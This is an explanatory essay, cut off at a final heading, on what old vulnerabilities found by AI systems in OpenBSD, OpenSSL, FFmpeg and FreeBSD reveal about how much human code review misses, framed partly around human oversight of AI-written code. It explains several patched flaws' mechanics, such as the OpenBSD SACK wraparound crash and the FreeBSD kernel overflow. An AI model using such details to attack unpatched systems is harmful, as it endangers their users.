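# What long-missed software flaws found by AI show about how much human review misses

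## Why a flaw found late says something about the reviewers who missed it

A software flaw is a mistake in a program's code that makes the program do something its developers did not intend. Many flaws are ordinary bugs. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example to crash a machine or take control of it. Developers look for both by reading and running code, before and after release, but they miss some.

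In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began to find large numbers of long-missed flaws, often in code that specialists had reviewed for years. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a model from the AI company Anthropic had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in about a month. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Each of these flaws is a known miss, but a count of misses isn't enough to work out what share of flaws human reviewers catch.

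Many methods for keeping AI systems safe depend on a person noticing subtle errors in what an AI has written. People who design these methods need to know what share of such errors skilled reviewers notice, which they can't work out from a list of missed errors alone.

### How developers check code

In code review, a developer reads another developer's proposed change before it goes into a program, raises questions, and either approves it or sends it back. Many open-source projects, including Android and Chromium OS, require this step, as *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) notes. A human reviewer can judge things that a testing tool cannot, such as whether the change does what its author intended. But the reviewer mostly reads a diff, the list of added and deleted lines, and a flaw may depend on lines that the diff leaves out. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities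 Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw in Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code. After the change, one part of the program expected one kind of table index while a caller still passed another, and a reader had to look at unchanged code as well to understand the mismatch.

Review comments also rarely concern security. *SeRe* (2026) summarises work by Di Biase and colleagues, who found that only 1% of review comments in Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, were about security. *SecureReviewer* (2025) cites Yu and colleagues, who found that security defects made up under 1% of the discussion in 430,000 open-source comments. These low shares don't by themselves show that reviewers miss flaws, because code with few security flaws would attract few security comments even from sharp reviewers. A study by Thompson and Wagner, also summarised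 in *SeRe*, is slightly more relevant. It found that across 3,126 open-source projects, thorough reviews were associated with fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference.

An audit is a planned search of existing code for flaws, usually by specialists. Auditors can follow a suspicion through the whole program, and they sometimes find flaws that years of automated testing missed. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that in December 2024 a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, which handles video and audio on many Linux desktops, even though it had undergone seven years of continuous automated testing. But an audit has a budget and a scope, and code outside the scope may go unread.

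The automated testing in that case was fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service, fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. In GStreamer, the fuzzers ran only about 19% of the code, so they could not crash the rest. Fuzzers can also miss flaws in code they do run. GitHub gives the example of a function that ran 1,910 times without crashing, although one exact value in one input field would have made it divide by zero. Some flaws need an input of more than two gigabytes, but a common fuzzer stops at one megabyte. Others take seconds or hours to appear, and fuzzers usually allow only a few milliseconds for each run.

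Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) measure these gaps in *The Impact of Magma*. Their test suite, Magma, consists of real programs into which researchers have put back flaws that developers had already fixed, so they know where each one is. In a trial of the 2025 version, three fuzzers ran for 24 hours on nine programs containing 127 such flaws. They reached the code of 77 and triggered 43. For the other 34 they reached, a fuzzer ran the faulty lines but never produced the conditions that make them fail.

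A sanitizer is a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs and so confirms that a reported flaw is real. Sanitizers help fuzzing because a program that writes a few bytes in the wrong place often keeps running without crashing. Hazimeh and colleagues consider them well suited to memory corruption and invalid arithmetic. They are much less useful when a program slowly exhausts its memory. They can't detect a semantic flaw, where the program runs without error but does the wrong thing, unless someone supplies a description of the correct behavior. For example, a login check that accepts a wrong password causes no memory error, so catching it takes someone who knows what the code is for.

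### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer or tool finds flaws. Recall is the share of the flaws present that the reviewer or tool finds. Precision is the share of the reported flaws that are real. Calculating either requires a ground truth, meaning the set of flaws that everyone accepts as real.

Precision is easier to measure than recall because each report can be checked. Carlini and colleagues write that they sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws that an earlier Anthropic model had found, and all 112 proved real, a precision of 100%. The recall of that search is still unknown, since 112 could have been most of the flaws in Firefox or a small fraction of them. Raising recall can also lower precision. Charoenwet and colleagues, again according to *SeRe*, found that combining several automated code checkers caught more vulnerabilities, but 76% of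 the warnings were irrelevant.

Even precision depends on what counts as a false alarm. Yang and colleagues gave AI reviewers 265 historical code changes, each with one known vulnerability to find, and defined recall as the fraction of those vulnerabilities that a reviewer correctly explained. They did not count every other report as a mistake, because a change may well contain other flaws that nobody has listed.

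Recall, the share of all flaws that reviewers find, is hard to measure because nobody has a list of all the flaws in a large program. RIT's *Defect Removal Metrics*, a set of slides from a software engineering course, notes that any figure that depends on the total number of defects will change as people find more of them. The slides also warn that if testing turns up many bugs, the finished product will probably have many too.

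A program's reputation for being well searched is a poor guide to how many flaws it contains. People had heavily audited and fuzzed ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, and the security researcher Hanno Böck remarked that the flaws that were trivial to find by fuzzing were gone. Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick* reports that two engineers then added it and its sister program GraphicsMagick to OSS-Fuzz. Security issues began to appear within hours, and the count for the two programs eventually passed 425. Böck may have been right about the trivial ones, but hundreds of other flaws remained, and nobody could have known that beforehand.

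Researchers who test automated code checkers face the same problem. *Evaluating Bug Finders*, which reports on a trial of 14 such tools, concludes that test material can have only two of the three properties it needs: relevance to real code, enough flaws for meaningful statistics, and ground truth, meaning a record of where the flaws are. *Improving Software Assurance through Static Analysis Tool Expositions* describes the resulting compromises. Ordinary production code is realistic and plentiful, but nobody knows where its flaws are. Code with catalogued vulnerabilities is realistic and has known flaws, but too few of them. Artificial code can contain any number of known flaws but may not resemble code that people write.

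### Ways to estimate the total

One published method is to plant known flaws and count how many the reviewers find. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes it as a way to learn the rate at which a company's own security testers find flaws, and Magma applies the same idea to fuzzers.

Another way to measure what reviewers miss is to wait for customers to find it. Jones (2011), in *Software Defect Removal Efficiency*, divides the number of defects a development team finds before release by the total of those and the defects customers report in the first 90 days. If the team finds 90 and customers report 10, the result is 90%. By this kind of measure, Jones puts informal peer reviews at 35% to 60% and formal code inspections, which follow a set procedure, at 60% to 96%.

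One can also estimate how many flaws remain by comparing the results of independent finders. If two of them keep finding the same flaws, few others are probably left. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains this method with the example of a biologist who catches frogs, marks and releases them, then counts how many marked frogs turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992.

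Waiting is the method that bears most directly on old flaws, and its results depend heavily on the length of the wait. Jones, who counts for 90 days, points out that an industry group that stops after 30 gets higher scores than he does. Vulnerabilities take far longer than either period to surface. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 5,914 of them in 11 open-source projects and found that, on average, about four years passed between the change that introduced a vulnerability and its fix. They also found that these lifetimes roughly follow an exponential curve. On such a curve, with a mean of four years, only about 6% of the vulnerabilities present at release would be fixed within 90 days. A 90-day count may be adequate for defects that annoy customers at once, but it would leave out nearly all the vulnerabilities reviewers missed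 and make the reviewers look much better than they were.

AI discoveries help measure review because they reveal missed flaws that might otherwise have stayed hidden for another decade. These flaws fill in a previously unknown part of the denominator, but it is a mistake to treat that part as the whole.

### Two hundred flaws

Suppose a program starts with 200 flaws. Review catches 150 of them, tests and users find another 30, and 20 remain. Years later, an AI system finds 15 of those 20.

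Review caught none of those 15, so someone who looks only at them will put its recall at zero. Review caught 150 of the 195 flaws now known, or 77%. Its true recall is 150 of 200, or 75%.

Recall is zero in this sample however good the reviewers were, because the sample includes only flaws that review missed. That would be true of 15 flaws or 15,000. A second program could give the same result with much worse review. Suppose it also has 200 flaws, but review catches only 50 and tests and users find 130. Again 20 survive, and AI finds 15 of them.

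| Flaws counted | First program: review catches 150 | Second program: review catches 50 |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 that AI found late | 0% | 0% |
| All 195 known flaws | 77% | 26% |
| All 200 flaws | 75% | 25% |

One program's reviewers are three times as good as the other's, but the late-found flaws don't show the difference, so the headlines about the two programs would be identical.

The 77% figure is close to the truth only because the example leaves just five flaws undiscovered. If 100 were still in the code, review would have caught 150 of 295, or 51%, but the estimate from known flaws would still be 77%. Undiscovered flaws are all misses, so leaving them out always makes reviewers look better than they are. Forgotten catches have the opposite effect. If half of the 150 catches had left no record, there would be 120 known flaws, 75 of them caught by review, and its apparent recall would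 drop to 63%. In a real program both errors occur, and usually nobody knows the size of either.

Late-found flaws are also an unrepresentative sample of the flaws reviewers miss. Carlini and colleagues remark that most trivial bugs are already gone from heavily audited code, so what remains is hard to find almost by definition. Yang and colleagues caution that their own targets had all eventually been disclosed and fixed, and that flaws still undiscovered may be different again. Reviewers necessarily missed every late-found flaw, but even a mixed record on such hard cases would be a poor guide to how often they catch a typical flaw.

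A flaw found late proves that anyone who read the code in the meantime missed it, which is enough to refute a claim that an audit had left the code clean. To calculate a miss rate, one must also count the flaws that reviewers caught. These are hard to count because a flaw spotted before merging tends to end as a comment and a corrected line, without an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. To find Chromium OS reviews that had caught a security defect, *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* had to search 404,878 reviews by keyword and then check the candidates by hand.

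## OpenBSD and OpenSSL: old flaws in code known to have been audited

A missed flaw is better evidence about reviewers if they are known to have read the code that contained it. For most software, nobody can check whether they did. The OpenBSD operating system and OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt connections, are partial exceptions. OpenBSD's developers have audited their system since 1996, and technology companies paid for extra work on OpenSSL, including an audit, after a notorious flaw in 2014. AI systems have since found old flaws in both.

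### How OpenBSD audits its code

According to OpenBSD, its audit team usually has six to twelve members, who go through every critical component file by file. Different people often audit the same code at different times. When they find a new type of security problem, they often have to recheck files.

The auditors mostly look for ordinary mistakes. OpenBSD's *Code Audited for Errors*, a slide from a talk, argues that deciding whether a bug is exploitable isn't worth the time, so an auditor should fix it and move on. The auditors had found thousands of errors by the time of that talk.

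This policy should help them catch vulnerabilities, since an auditor can remove one without recognising it. But it also means that many of the vulnerabilities they fixed never reached a vulnerability database. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) mentions that before version 2.2 the developers fixed numerous vulnerabilities without reporting them.

A tradition of auditing also doesn't guarantee that anyone read a given line with care. *Development practises*, a page on isopenbsdsecu.re by a critic of OpenBSD, lists simple errors that reviewers missed. They include two arithmetic overflows in memory-mapping code, which OpenBSD fixed in 2016. The critic argues that a standard sanitizer should have caught them.

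### The 1998 flaw

In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a flaw in OpenBSD that an attacker could use to crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP. The flaw was in the code for selective acknowledgement (SACK), which OpenBSD added in 1998. TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic, numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can report what has arrived. At first a receiver could only acknowledge everything up to some point, so if packet 3 of 10 went missing, the sender had to send packets 3 to 10 again. SACK, an extension proposed in 1996, lets the receiver list the separate ranges it has received.

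Carlini and colleagues explain that the sending machine keeps a list of holes, which are ranges of bytes it has sent but the other side has not yet acknowledged. A new acknowledgement can shrink a hole, delete it, or add another at the end of the list. Before changing the list, the code checks that the end of the acknowledged range is valid, but it doesn't check the start. This is usually harmless on its own, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

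The crash happens elsewhere in the same routine. If a single acknowledgement deletes the only hole and also requires a new one, the code tries to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer exists. This requires the start of the range to be at or below the start of the hole and also above the highest byte acknowledged so far. No ordinary number can be both, so a careful reader could conclude that this case never occurs.

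That conclusion is wrong because TCP's numbers wrap round to zero after about four billion. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other, which works as long as they are less than about two billion apart, as genuine TCP numbers always are. Similarly, on a clock face, one o'clock is just after twelve and eleven is just before it, but six could be either. The code never checks the start of the range, so the start can be far enough from the other numbers to come out as both too low and too high.

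So a reader could examine each part and reasonably move on. The missing check makes no difference to normal traffic, the crash looks impossible, and the comparison method is correct for every number that TCP really uses. To see the vulnerability, the reader has to notice that the missing check undermines the assumption behind the comparison, and that only the comparison ruled out the crash.

OpenBSD's auditors didn't need to follow that whole chain of reasoning, though. Their policy was to fix errors without working out whether anyone could exploit them. An auditor who noticed the unchecked start and added the obvious check would have removed the vulnerability without knowing about the crash. The error they missed, or saw and left alone, was therefore more ordinary than the full chain suggests. People also had reason to look at this code in 2005, when OpenBSD fixed other flaws in its SACK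 handling that could crash a machine (CVE-2005-0960).

Anthropic's search took about a thousand runs of the model and cost under $20,000. The researchers had each run focus on a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain bugs. The runs produced several dozen findings besides the SACK flaw, which was the most critical. The run that found the SACK flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues caution that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. Most of the runs were looking at other files, so these results don't imply that the model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting the flaw.

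### How long OpenBSD's known vulnerabilities lasted

One flaw that lasted 27 years could be a freak. Two studies of OpenBSD give some idea of what is normal.

Ozment and Schechter collected all 140 vulnerabilities that people reported in the seven and a half years after the release of OpenBSD 2.3 in May 1998. They then went through old versions of the source code by hand to find out when each had first appeared. Of the 140, 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3. At least 61% of the lines in the final version they studied also dated from version 2.3, so the old code's share of the vulnerabilities roughly matched its share of the lines. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the 87.

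The two researchers also tried to estimate how many of the original vulnerabilities were left. Reports of them had fallen from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The researchers fitted seven statistical models to the times between reports, and only one predicted the data acceptably. Under that model, an estimated 67.6% had been found by the end of the study, which would leave about 40 still in the code in late 2005.

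This is one of the few published attempts to estimate the total number of flaws OpenBSD missed. It's shaky because the model assumes that a slowdown in reports means the flaws are running out. Reports could slow for other reasons, such as people losing interest in seven-year-old code. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge this. They would have liked to adjust for effort and skill, but vulnerability reports don't include how many people looked, or for how long. Even if 67.6% is right, it is the share of flaws that everyone, auditors included, found over seven and a half years, out of those that remained after the first two years of auditing. It therefore doesn't measure the recall of OpenBSD's auditors.

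Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 2020 and collected 263 vulnerabilities. Half of them lasted no more than 477 days, and 90% lasted under 7.3 years. The 477 days is much shorter than the earlier study's 2.6 years, but the two teams counted differently. Ozment and Schechter's 2.6 years covers only vulnerabilities already in the 1998 version, and they used the earliest possible start date when they were unsure. Shi and colleagues included vulnerabilities from every later release, some of them too recent to have lasted more than a few years.

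Their dating method also tends to shorten the measured lifetimes. They traced the lines changed by a fix back to the release in which those lines first appeared. When the lines came from different releases, the main analysis used the latest one. For example, when OpenBSD fixed one flaw in 2017, it deleted 64 lines, of which 63 first appeared in release 6.2 and one in release 4.5. The flaw is either very new or many years old, depending on which line is used. The earliest and latest dates agreed for only 38% of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities.

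By either study's figures, 27 years is an extreme lifetime for a flaw. But the SACK flaw was probably in the code for nearly all of both study periods, and neither team could count it because nobody had found it yet. Lifetime studies include only flaws that have been found and fixed. Other flaws of the same age may still be in the code, so the real tail of long lifetimes could be a good deal longer than in these figures. Lifetime figures for the Linux kernel and other projects have the same problem.

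Some evidence favours the auditors. For each point in time, Shi and colleagues counted the vulnerabilities that were already in the code but that people found only later. On average, OpenBSD had 3.86 of these per million lines and Firefox had 45.94. They link OpenBSD's lower numbers partly to its manual audit of the whole code base. But they admit that more people use Firefox, so more people search it, and that a program nobody searches would have a count of zero. It's therefore hard to say how much of the twelvefold difference comes from auditing.

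### Heartbleed and the money that followed

OpenSSL had far more users than OpenBSD and, until 2014, far fewer people maintaining it. At the end of 2011, a contributor added support for heartbeats, short messages that one computer sends another to check that the connection is still alive. The sender includes some data and states its length, and the other computer sends the data back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length against the amount of data it received. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim it was much longer, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of whatever came next in OpenSSL's memory, possibly including passwords and private keys.

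One of OpenSSL's main developers reviewed the change before it went in and missed the flaw, which reached users in March 2012 and stayed in the code for two years. In spring 2014, two parties found it independently within weeks of each other. Neel Mehta, a security researcher at Google, found it while auditing the source code. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish firm that sells security-testing software, found it while improving one of their products and named it Heartbleed.

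Heartbleed was much easier to recognise than the SACK flaw. Every security reviewer knows that a program must check a length it receives from an untrusted source, and the mistake was visible within a single function. It probably went unnoticed for two years because hardly anyone was looking. At the time, OpenSSL had one person working on it full time and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

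After Heartbleed, about a dozen technology companies set up a fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. It paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and for an audit, which the security firm NCC Group began in 2015. The auditors planned to focus on TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, and to give some attention to other parts. In 2016 Google started OSS-Fuzz, partly in response to Heartbleed, and OpenSSL became one of the programs it tested continuously. From then on OpenSSL was heavily examined, although much of that scrutiny went to the parts that handle web traffic.

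In 2024 Google found a flaw that all of this had missed. Someone has to write a small program, called a fuzz target, to pass a fuzzer's inputs to a particular function, and functions without a target may go untested for years. Google had a language model write new targets for many open-source projects. One of them exposed an error in OpenSSL's code for an uncommon family of elliptic curves, a kind of mathematics used in encryption. With unusual settings, the code could write outside the memory set aside for it. Google's engineers thought the flaw had probably been there for two decades, and that existing human-written targets couldn't have found it.

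That flaw survived so long for fairly mundane reasons. The fuzzers ran for eight years without targeting the code that contained it. Human readers could have found it in that time, but the code handles a feature that few programs use.

### Twelve flaws from one firm

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL (2026) announced fixes for twelve vulnerabilities and credited all of them to researchers at AISLE, a security firm that uses an AI system to search for flaws. Another researcher independently reported one of the twelve 33 days after AISLE did. AISLE had started searching OpenSSL in August 2025. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the firm as saying that it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 catalogue numbers.

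In its own account, AISLE emphasises the age of these flaws, dating some to 1998, and argues that manual review has "significant limits". OpenSSL doesn't give the year each flaw was introduced, but its *Vulnerabilities 3.6* lists the versions each one affects. The release date of the oldest affected version gives the flaw's minimum age.

| Oldest version listed as affected | Release date | Number of flaws | Minimum age in January 2026 |
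|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.2 | January 2015 | 3 | 11 years |
| 1.1.1 | September 2018 | 4 | 7 years |
| 3.0 | September 2021 | 1 | 4 years |
| 3.3 | April 2024 | 2 | 21 months |
| 3.4 | October 2024 | 1 | 15 months |
| 3.5 | April 2025 | 1 | 9 months |

OpenSSL doesn't check versions older than 1.0.2, the oldest it still supports for any customer. The three flaws in the top row could therefore easily go back to the 1990s, as AISLE, which found them, believes, but OpenSSL's list supports only "at least 11 years". The ages of the twelve flaws are mixed. Five were in code less than five years old, and the newest had been out for nine months. Those five are too recent to be evidence that generations of reviewers failed.

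The older flaws were less serious. OpenSSL rated all seven in the top two rows as low severity. The one flaw it rated high dates from version 3.0. The code copied part of an encrypted message into a fixed amount of space without checking that it would fit, which is close to a textbook error.

OpenSSL's descriptions of the seven flaws suggest why they lasted. One is in a filter that OpenSSL doesn't use by default for encrypted connections. Another affects only programs that bypass the normal interface and call a low-level encryption routine directly. A third is in code for checking digital timestamps, which use a protocol that OpenSSL describes as not widely used, and a fourth is in an interface it calls legacy. The other three involve PKCS#12, a file format people usually use to store their own private keys, so programs seldom open PKCS#12 files from strangers. An auditor with limited time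 would reasonably give all seven low priority.

The 2015 audit is a weak test of reviewers for the same reason. Only the three flaws in the top row are known to have been in OpenSSL at the time, and none is in the TLS code that the auditors planned to focus on.

A second pattern is that three of the seven flaws are the same mistake. OpenSSL often handles data that can be one of several types, and its code has to check the type before using the data. The timestamp code, the PKCS#12 code and the legacy interface all lacked this check. One or more programmers made the error three times, and everyone who read that code missed it. OpenSSL (2026) announced in August that the same check was also missing from the code that handles certificate requests. Two people had reported that flaw within two days of each other in July, about five months after OpenSSL published the other three.

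Repeated mistakes like this make reviewers' errors less independent. If reviewers have learned to look for one kind of mistake and not another, adding more reviewers like them won't help much. This is presumably why OpenBSD's auditors recheck old files each time they learn of a new kind of problem.

### When several people find the same old flaw

In January, only one of OpenSSL's twelve flaws had more than one independent finder, but that soon changed. Fort, who works at AISLE, reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE found five of the seven flaws fixed in the April release. Anthropic also reported one of those five, 63 days after AISLE did, and Fort adds that other teams had independently reported two more. OpenSSL (2026) announced 18 further flaws in June.

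| OpenSSL release in 2026 | Flaws fixed | Reported by more than one party |
|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 1 |
| April | 7 | at least 3 |
| June | 18 | 6 |
| August | 9 | 4 |

Some of the shared flaws were old. One of those in the June release is in the code that decrypts password-protected messages. OpenSSL used an optional field in these messages without checking that it was there. The flaw affects version 1.0.2, so it had been in the library for at least 11 years when four parties separately reported it between 20 April and 18 May 2026. Two parties, four days apart, found another flaw in the same area that was also at least 11 years old.

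This suggests that a flaw can last for a decade without being extraordinarily hard to find. A missing field is not subtle, and four parties wouldn't all have noticed it in the same month if it were. It seems much more likely that few people had searched that code until many people with new tools did so at once.

Long waits before publication may explain some of the duplicate reports, because a flaw can collect them only until OpenSSL publishes it. But the waits before the August release were mostly between one and two months, which is too short to explain all of them. The finders may also be less independent than they look. OpenSSL names an AI company in connection with some of the reports, and for most of the others gives only a name and an employer. If several finders used the same model, they would tend to find the same flaws.

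At least one of the old flaws was serious. OpenSSL rated the worst flaw in the June release high severity because it might let an attacker run code, and that flaw also affects version 1.0.2. It was in the code that verifies signed messages, and the researcher who reported it worked with Anthropic's Claude. So the link between age and low severity in the January release doesn't hold in general.

### Why surviving ten reviews can mean several things

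A flaw can get past many reviewers without each of them being poor at spotting flaws, as the arithmetic of repeated review shows.

Suppose ten people review a program, and each has a 30% chance of catching any given flaw, regardless of what the others catch. The chance that all ten miss a flaw is 0.7^10, or about 0.028. Together they would catch about 97% of flaws and miss about 6 out of 200, even though each reviewer alone would miss 70%.

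If many people have examined a program and plenty of flaws remain, one of these assumptions must be wrong, though not necessarily the 30%. Perhaps some flaws are harder to find than others. If each reviewer has a 55% chance of catching each flaw in the easier half and a 5% chance for each in the harder half, the average is still 30%, but ten reviewers leave about 60 of 200 flaws, nearly all of them hard ones. The reviewers may also think alike, and if all ten catch the same 30%, the last nine add nothing. It is also possible that only two of the ten ever opened the file.

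| What the ten reviewers are like | Share of flaws caught | Flaws left out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Each has a 30% chance with every flaw | 97% | 6 |
| Each has a 55% chance with half the flaws and 5% with the rest | 70% | 60 |
| All ten catch the same 30% | 30% | 140 |
| Only two of them read the code | 51% | 98 |

In every row, a reviewer catches 30% of the code's flaws on average, but the number of flaws left ranges from 6 to 140. That number alone is therefore not enough to infer how good the reviewers were.

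The cases in this section seem to fall in different rows. The SACK flaw may well have been hard to find, since seeing the danger takes three steps and each step looks safe. Heartbleed and the 2024 flaw look more like flaws in code that too few people or fuzzers had examined. The repeated missing type check could reflect a blind spot that reviewers shared. None of these explanations is certain. For instance, few people may have read the SACK code after 2005, in which case the flaw's subtlety hardly mattered. The type checks were missing from rarely used code, which perhaps nobody was reviewing, so there may have been no blind spot.

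The several dozen findings from Anthropic's search also don't show what share of OpenBSD's errors its auditors missed. The auditors had found thousands by the time of their talk. If, for illustration, they had found 3,000 and that was 97% of the total, about 90 would remain, more than enough to account for those findings. If 3,000 was only half of the total, another 3,000 would remain, and the search might have produced the same results.

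Telling these possibilities apart would require knowing who read each file, when, how carefully, and what they were looking for. OpenSSL now publishes who found each flaw and when it was reported, which is more than many projects do, but these records leave out anyone who read a file and found nothing.

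## FFmpeg and FreeBSD: deciding when a flaw began and whether anyone had found it before

A claim that reviewers missed a flaw for some number of years depends on when the flaw began and whether anyone had already found it. Deciding either takes judgement, as two of Anthropic's best-known finds from 2026 show. One flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses to encode and decode video. The other was in the code that FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, uses to share files over a network.

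### A marker that matched a real slice

H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into one or more slices. Each slice is a run of squares, 16 pixels by 16. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a square, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighboring square, but only if both belong to the same slice. So FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each square belongs to.

Carlini and colleagues explain that FFmpeg first fills this table with −1 to mark each position as not yet owned by any slice. A 16-bit table entry stores −1 as 65,535, the largest number it can hold. The slice counter had no upper limit, so if a frame contained 65,536 slices, one of them would get the number 65,535, the same as the marker.

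The table also has a spare entry for each row, which stands for a position outside the picture and always holds the marker. When the decoder processed slice 65,535 at the edge of the frame, the slice's number matched the spare entry, so the decoder treated the position outside the picture as a neighbouring square. It then wrote a few bytes outside its allocated memory. Carlini and colleagues don't consider the flaw critical and think an attacker would struggle to use it. FFmpeg fixed it in March 2026 by rejecting any slice numbered 65,535 or higher.

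A reader could easily see all of this code and find nothing wrong. Filling a table with −1 is common practice in C, and real video has a handful of slices per frame. The reader would notice the danger only by asking what happens when a frame has tens of thousands of slices.

### Why fuzzers didn't find it

Fuzzers have tested FFmpeg for years and were still finding flaws in it when Anthropic's model found this one. FFmpeg's log of changes for 6 to 16 March 2026 contains ten other fixes that developers credited to continuous fuzzing. The fuzzers missed this flaw because triggering it required an input they had almost no chance of producing.

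A fuzzer typically starts from sample files and alters them at random. The altered files mostly look like ordinary or slightly damaged video, with an ordinary number of slices. In a well-formed video, every slice contains at least one square, so a frame with 65,536 slices would have to be at least 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, and at that size each square would need its own slice. Even at a few bytes each, the slice headers alone would take up hundreds of kilobytes, and fuzzers generally favour small files because these are faster to test.

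Modern fuzzers usually keep an altered file if it makes the program run new code, then alter it further, so they can work towards an unusual input in stages. That doesn't help here. Slice 60,000 runs the same code as slice 600, so a fuzzer gets no signal that it is getting closer until the collision happens.

Some fuzzers also record the constants that a program compares its input with and insert them into the file. This works well when a field in the file has to equal 65,535, but the decoder gets the slice number by counting slices, so the file has no such field. A person who had noticed the marker could have worked out the dangerous number in a minute, but a fuzzer would have had to build a frame with enough slices to reach it.

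### What a reviewer in 2005 could have reported

Carlini and colleagues trace the use of −1 as a marker to 2003, when FFmpeg's developers added H.264. They say it became a vulnerability in 2010, when someone reworked the code. When the model found the flaw, it was 23 years old counting from 2003, or 16 counting from 2010. They call it a 16-year-old vulnerability, the more cautious choice.

FFmpeg's *CVS* log for May 2005 shows that the older code also used 8-bit entries for the slice table, in which −1 comes out as 255. The same log shows a developer changing two neighbouring tables from 16-bit to 32-bit entries, a couple of lines below the one that filled the slice table with the marker. So at least one person was thinking about the size of numbers while working close to the future flaw.

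That developer could fairly have been expected to notice that a real slice might one day have the number 255, and perhaps to report this as an ordinary weakness and suggest a limit. Nobody could have reported the vulnerability then, because it depended on a change made five years later. An auditor who followed OpenBSD's policy of fixing errors without asking whether they were exploitable might have fixed the weakness anyway, but that is a demanding standard for everyone who read the file.

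The code still used 255 as the marker in October 2008, when *r15736* (michael, 2008) replaced some fixed slice numbers with a named constant. FFmpeg later changed the marker to 65,535, which probably made the mistake harder to find by accident. A log that one user sent to FFmpeg shows a real video with more than 120 slices in a frame, about half of 255 but far below 65,535.

People also came close to the flaw in 2010, when Niedermayer's *Always reset slice_table* fixed a case where the table kept slice numbers from the previous frame. An old number could match a new slice's number, and the decoder would then use a slice that didn't exist. This was much the same confusion in the same table. The fix was to reset the table every time, but that doesn't help if the marker itself can match a slice's number.

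In June of that year, another developer, Dark Shikari, answered a question in *MAX_SLICES in H.264 / Also, FMO* about videos with more than 16 slices, the limit in a different part of the decoder. Dark Shikari said that exceeding this limit almost never broke anything. By 2011 FFmpeg printed a warning when a video exceeded the limit, and advised users to raise it if the picture looked wrong. A later reader of that warning might well have assumed that someone had already thought about large slice counts.

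It is therefore fairest to count misses from the 2010 rework. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer has missed the flaw since then. That must be right if nobody reported it, but it doesn't show how many people have read this part of the decoder.

### The FreeBSD flaw and an advisory from 2007

The FreeBSD flaw, CVE-2026-4747, is much simpler. FreeBSD can share files through a system called NFS, and an optional module checks who sent each request. During this check, the module copied part of the request into a 128-byte space that had only 96 bytes free, but it allowed up to 400 bytes to be copied. FreeBSD (2026) announced a fix on 26 March and warned that an attacker could run code in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Machines without the module loaded were not at risk from the kernel flaw.

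An ordinary request needs only about 36 of the 96 bytes, so normal use would never have exposed the mistake. But any security reviewer who read the routine carefully should have recognised it. Carlini found it hard to believe that nobody had. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, which includes his message to FreeBSD, quotes him as about 99% sure but uneasy, because "this feels like something that would have been caught".

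The security firm Rival Security argues that the FreeBSD flaw had been caught years earlier in related code. The main evidence is an advisory from MIT (2007), which describes a closely matching flaw in MIT's version of Kerberos, a system for proving identity over a network.

| | MIT Kerberos | FreeBSD kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | svcauth_gss_validate | svc_rpc_gss_validate |
| Name of the space | rpchdr | rpchdr |
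| Size of the space | 128 bytes | 128 bytes |
| Limit on the copied data | 400 bytes | 400 bytes |
| Fix | September 2007 | March 2026 |

Two programmers would be very unlikely to independently choose the same name, size and inadequate limit. In a critical blog post, *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026), flyingpenguin says that both versions descend from code written at the University of Michigan in 2000. The match in the table supports some common origin, even if some details of that account are wrong.

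FreeBSD's kernel got the flaw 14 months after MIT's fix. Rabson (2008, *svn commit*) added the module on 3 November 2008 in a change that touched well over a hundred files. According to FreeBSD's history, the change put 3,218 new lines into the module's directory alone. Rabson wrote that he had tested the code extensively and believed it was stable, and it may well have been stable in normal use. Other developers made six changes in the same directory in June and July 2009, at least one of them to the file with the flaw, so the code didn't go entirely unread.

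Even the 2008 date is open to argument. FreeBSD also has a version of this code that runs outside the kernel, and Anthropic told FreeBSD that it has the same undersized space. That version already existed when Rabson made his change, and he edited it at the same time without touching the faulty routine. The mistake was therefore probably in FreeBSD before it reached the kernel, although it was far less dangerous outside the kernel. FreeBSD knows of no program in its base system that the older version exposed to attack.

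### Did people miss it?

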